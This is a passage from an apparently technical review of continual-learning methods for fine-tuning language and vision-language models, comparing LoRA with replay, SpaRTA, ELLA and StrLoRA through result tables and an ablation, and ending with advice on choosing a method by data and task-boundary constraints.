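| SpaRTA | 72.7 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 75.8 | 71.7 | 31.3 |
| SpaRTA with replay | 75.9 | 74.3 | 36.5 | 76.8 | 73.4 | 34.2 |
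| ELLA | | | | 77.6 | 74.2 | 33.3 |

On T5-Large, adding replay to a single LoRA raises its score by 34, 69 and 22 points. Replacing that LoRA with SpaRTA then adds another 2.6, 0.7 and 2.5 points. On Llama 3.1, the same replacement adds 0.2 points on four tasks and 1.1 on TRACE, and makes almost no difference on 15 tasks (73.44 against 73.46).

Replay and SpaRTA mostly prevent the same forgetting. On the four-task stream with T5-Large, replay alone adds 34.0 points and SpaRTA alone adds 33.4. If these gains were additive, the combination would score 106.7, above the maximum of 100. Either method alone leaves little room for improvement, especially on Llama 3.1, where a single LoRA already forgets much less. The exception is TRACE with T5-Large, where SpaRTA scored only 16.7 by itself and adding replay raised the score by 19.8 points.

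The extra machinery noticeably increases training time. Das Biswas and colleagues measured 4 minutes for one pass over the data with a single LoRA, with or without 2% replay, 4.5 minutes with ELLA or O-LoRA, and 6.5 minutes with DATA and 2% replay. DATA also had about six times as many trainable parameters.

On Llama 3.1, ELLA scored 0.3 to 1.0 points higher than a single LoRA with replay on all three streams. A penalty on frozen modules may therefore be able to replace a replay buffer when rules forbid keeping old data. This is a better reason to combine adapters and regularisers than the hope of a higher score.

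These tables have errors larger than many of the gains. O-LoRA's average for T5-Large on the 15 tasks is 69.6 in its own paper, 67.9 in Han and colleagues' table and 65.3 in Das Biswas and colleagues'. Han and colleagues' table also includes the scores that Das Biswas and colleagues list for O-LoRA, but labels them as O-LoRA with an add-on called MIGU, so one of the labels must be wrong. A difference of a point or two between papers is therefore not evidence that either method is better.

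A developer might also get the same gain from a method outside the three families. *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods* (2026) claims this for Muon, an alternative to the Adam optimiser.

Comparing SAPT with SpaRTA suggests that combining methods is worthwhile when one corrects a fault that the others cannot. SAPT uses replay to correct drift in its query network, which its adapters cannot correct themselves. There was also much more room for improvement on SAPT's instruction stream, where ordinary replay scored only 35.4. Adding SpaRTA to replay does not address a comparable remaining fault. But nobody has run both methods in the same setup on the same stream, so the difference in their gains may be due more to the tasks than to the methods' design.

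### Routed adapters with a stability penalty: StrLoRA

StrLoRA (May 2026) is for vision-language models whose training batches mix several tasks. It keeps four LoRA modules of rank 16 and never freezes them. For each example it does the following:

1. It averages the embeddings of the instruction's tokens, and a router turns the result into a probability for each module.
2. It keeps the two most probable modules.
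3. For every token of the input, it computes how much weight each of the two should have, from the token's own state and the instruction together.
4. It adds the weighted outputs to those of the frozen model.

Step 2 means that examples with similar instructions update the same modules, whatever else is in the batch. The penalty concerns the weights in step 3. StrLoRA keeps a slowly moving average of the parameters that set them, updated at each training step by

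$$\bar{\theta} \leftarrow 0.99 \, \bar{\theta} + 0.01 \, \theta.$$

It then penalises the KL divergence between the weights that the averaged parameters would give and the current weights. This needs no task boundaries because the average updates continuously. For the same reason, the average does not preserve the weights of any particular old task. It mostly reflects the last hundred or so steps, less than two chunks of the stream described next, so the penalty can only slow the drift.

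Che and colleagues built a stream of 25 chunks with 2,000 samples each. Each chunk mixes 1 to 11 randomly chosen datasets in varying proportions, and the model trains on it once. Performance is the average score over tests run after every chunk, and forgetting is the average percentage by which a score falls below its earlier best. If a dataset's best score was 40 and its current score is 30, forgetting is 25%. The overall figures cover nine of the 11 datasets, because the other two may have been in the models' pre-training data.

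For InternVL3.5 with 8 billion parameters, the results were as follows. The last column follows from the scores for each dataset.

| Method | Mean performance | Mean forgetting | Forgetting on Places365 | Forgetting on the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LoRA | 59.59 | 4.77 | 25.22 | 2.2 |
| One LoRA with replay | 59.35 | 5.24 | 28.85 | 2.3 |
| EWC | 58.68 | 4.11 | 21.62 | 1.9 |
| MoELoRA | 60.19 | 4.69 | 21.27 | 2.6 |
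| StrLoRA | 61.85 | 1.91 | 2.99 | 1.8 |

StrLoRA scores best, but plain LoRA is only 2.3 points behind, and neither replay nor EWC improves on plain LoRA. By contrast, when a stream delivers one complete task at a time, an unprotected LoRA can forget nearly everything it learned earlier.

A likely explanation, which Che and colleagues do not test, is that recurring tasks already act as replay. If a dataset comes back every few chunks, training on the stream refreshes what the model learned from it, and a replay buffer adds little. Places365, a set of photographs labelled by scene type, is the only dataset that stops appearing early, after chunk 11, and it accounts for almost 60% of plain LoRA's total forgetting. On the other eight datasets, every method in the table lost only about 2 to 3%.

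However, this explanation does not account for Places365, where forgetting was higher with replay than without it, even though a replay buffer should help most with a dataset that no longer appears. The buffer may have been too small or held too few Places365 images, but Che and colleagues do not give its size. The experiment therefore supports the idea that recurrence limits forgetting, but it provides little evidence of how well a good buffer would protect a task that does not recur.

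The ablation shows what each part of StrLoRA contributes:

| Modules chosen by instruction | Weights set per token | Stability penalty | Mean performance | Mean forgetting | Forgetting on Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 60.19 | 4.69 | 21.27 |
| Yes | No | No | 60.77 | 3.54 | 16.05 |
| No | Yes | No | 60.49 | 4.05 | 19.40 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 60.64 | 3.24 | 10.18 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 61.58 | 2.97 | 11.78 |
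| Yes | Yes | Yes | 61.85 | 1.91 | 2.99 |

(The paper's text gives forgetting of 3.24 for choosing modules by instruction alone, but the table gives 3.54, and 3.24 belongs to a different row.) Here the two families do complement each other. Routing accounts for most of the performance gain. The penalty adds only 0.27, but it cuts forgetting by about a third, almost entirely on Places365. It is surprising that an average with such a short memory protects a dataset that had been absent for 14 chunks, and a test in which several datasets disappear would make the finding more convincing.

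StrLoRA's gains over plain LoRA are modest and depend on settings. Halving the modules' rank from 16 to 8 lowered mean performance to 58.94, below plain LoRA. The advantage did carry over to a second model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, where StrLoRA scored 51.03 against 48.21 for plain LoRA and forgetting was 5.46 against 7.36.

StrLoRA compares less well with other methods when tasks arrive one at a time. On the CoIN benchmark, its final average was 61.9, with backward transfer of −6.6. Methods that freeze or merge modules at task boundaries, such as CART and CoPre-MoE, reached 70 or more with the same LLaVA-1.5 model, so a developer who knows the boundaries should use that information.

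### Choosing by constraint

Combining methods usually reduces forgetting by less than adding the first method does, so it makes sense to start with the simplest method that the constraints allow.

1. **May the developer keep old data?** If so, one LoRA with a small replay buffer is the place to start, and a reservoir buffer works even without task boundaries. The developer can then compare each task's final score with its score just after training. If the loss is small, a second family has little left to repair. If the model must also keep abilities that the buffer does not cover, a penalty on its outputs, as in KPIG, is the most promising addition.
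2. **If old data must go, are the task boundaries known?** If they are, a frozen module for each task with a penalty on overlap is a reasonable choice, and ELLA's results on Llama 3.1 suggest that it need not cost accuracy. SAPT is worth trying for varied tasks with written answers, provided that the rules allow a generator trained on the old inputs. Without boundaries, FiUni suits streams in which tasks come in blocks, and StrLoRA suits batches that mix them.
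3. **Do the tasks recur?** If every task returns often, plain LoRA may be enough, and the developer should test that before adding anything. The tasks to worry about are those that stop arriving. A small fixed test set for each task, kept out of training, would reveal the loss. Where privacy rules forbid keeping even that, the developer can write a few test examples by hand.

The answers can change during a stream. A support system may train on the same kinds of request for a year, then stop receiving training data for one of them when the company drops a product. If customers still ask about the old product occasionally, the model needs protection against forgetting that task as soon as the data stop. A developer who waits for the score to fall will need the old data to restore it.
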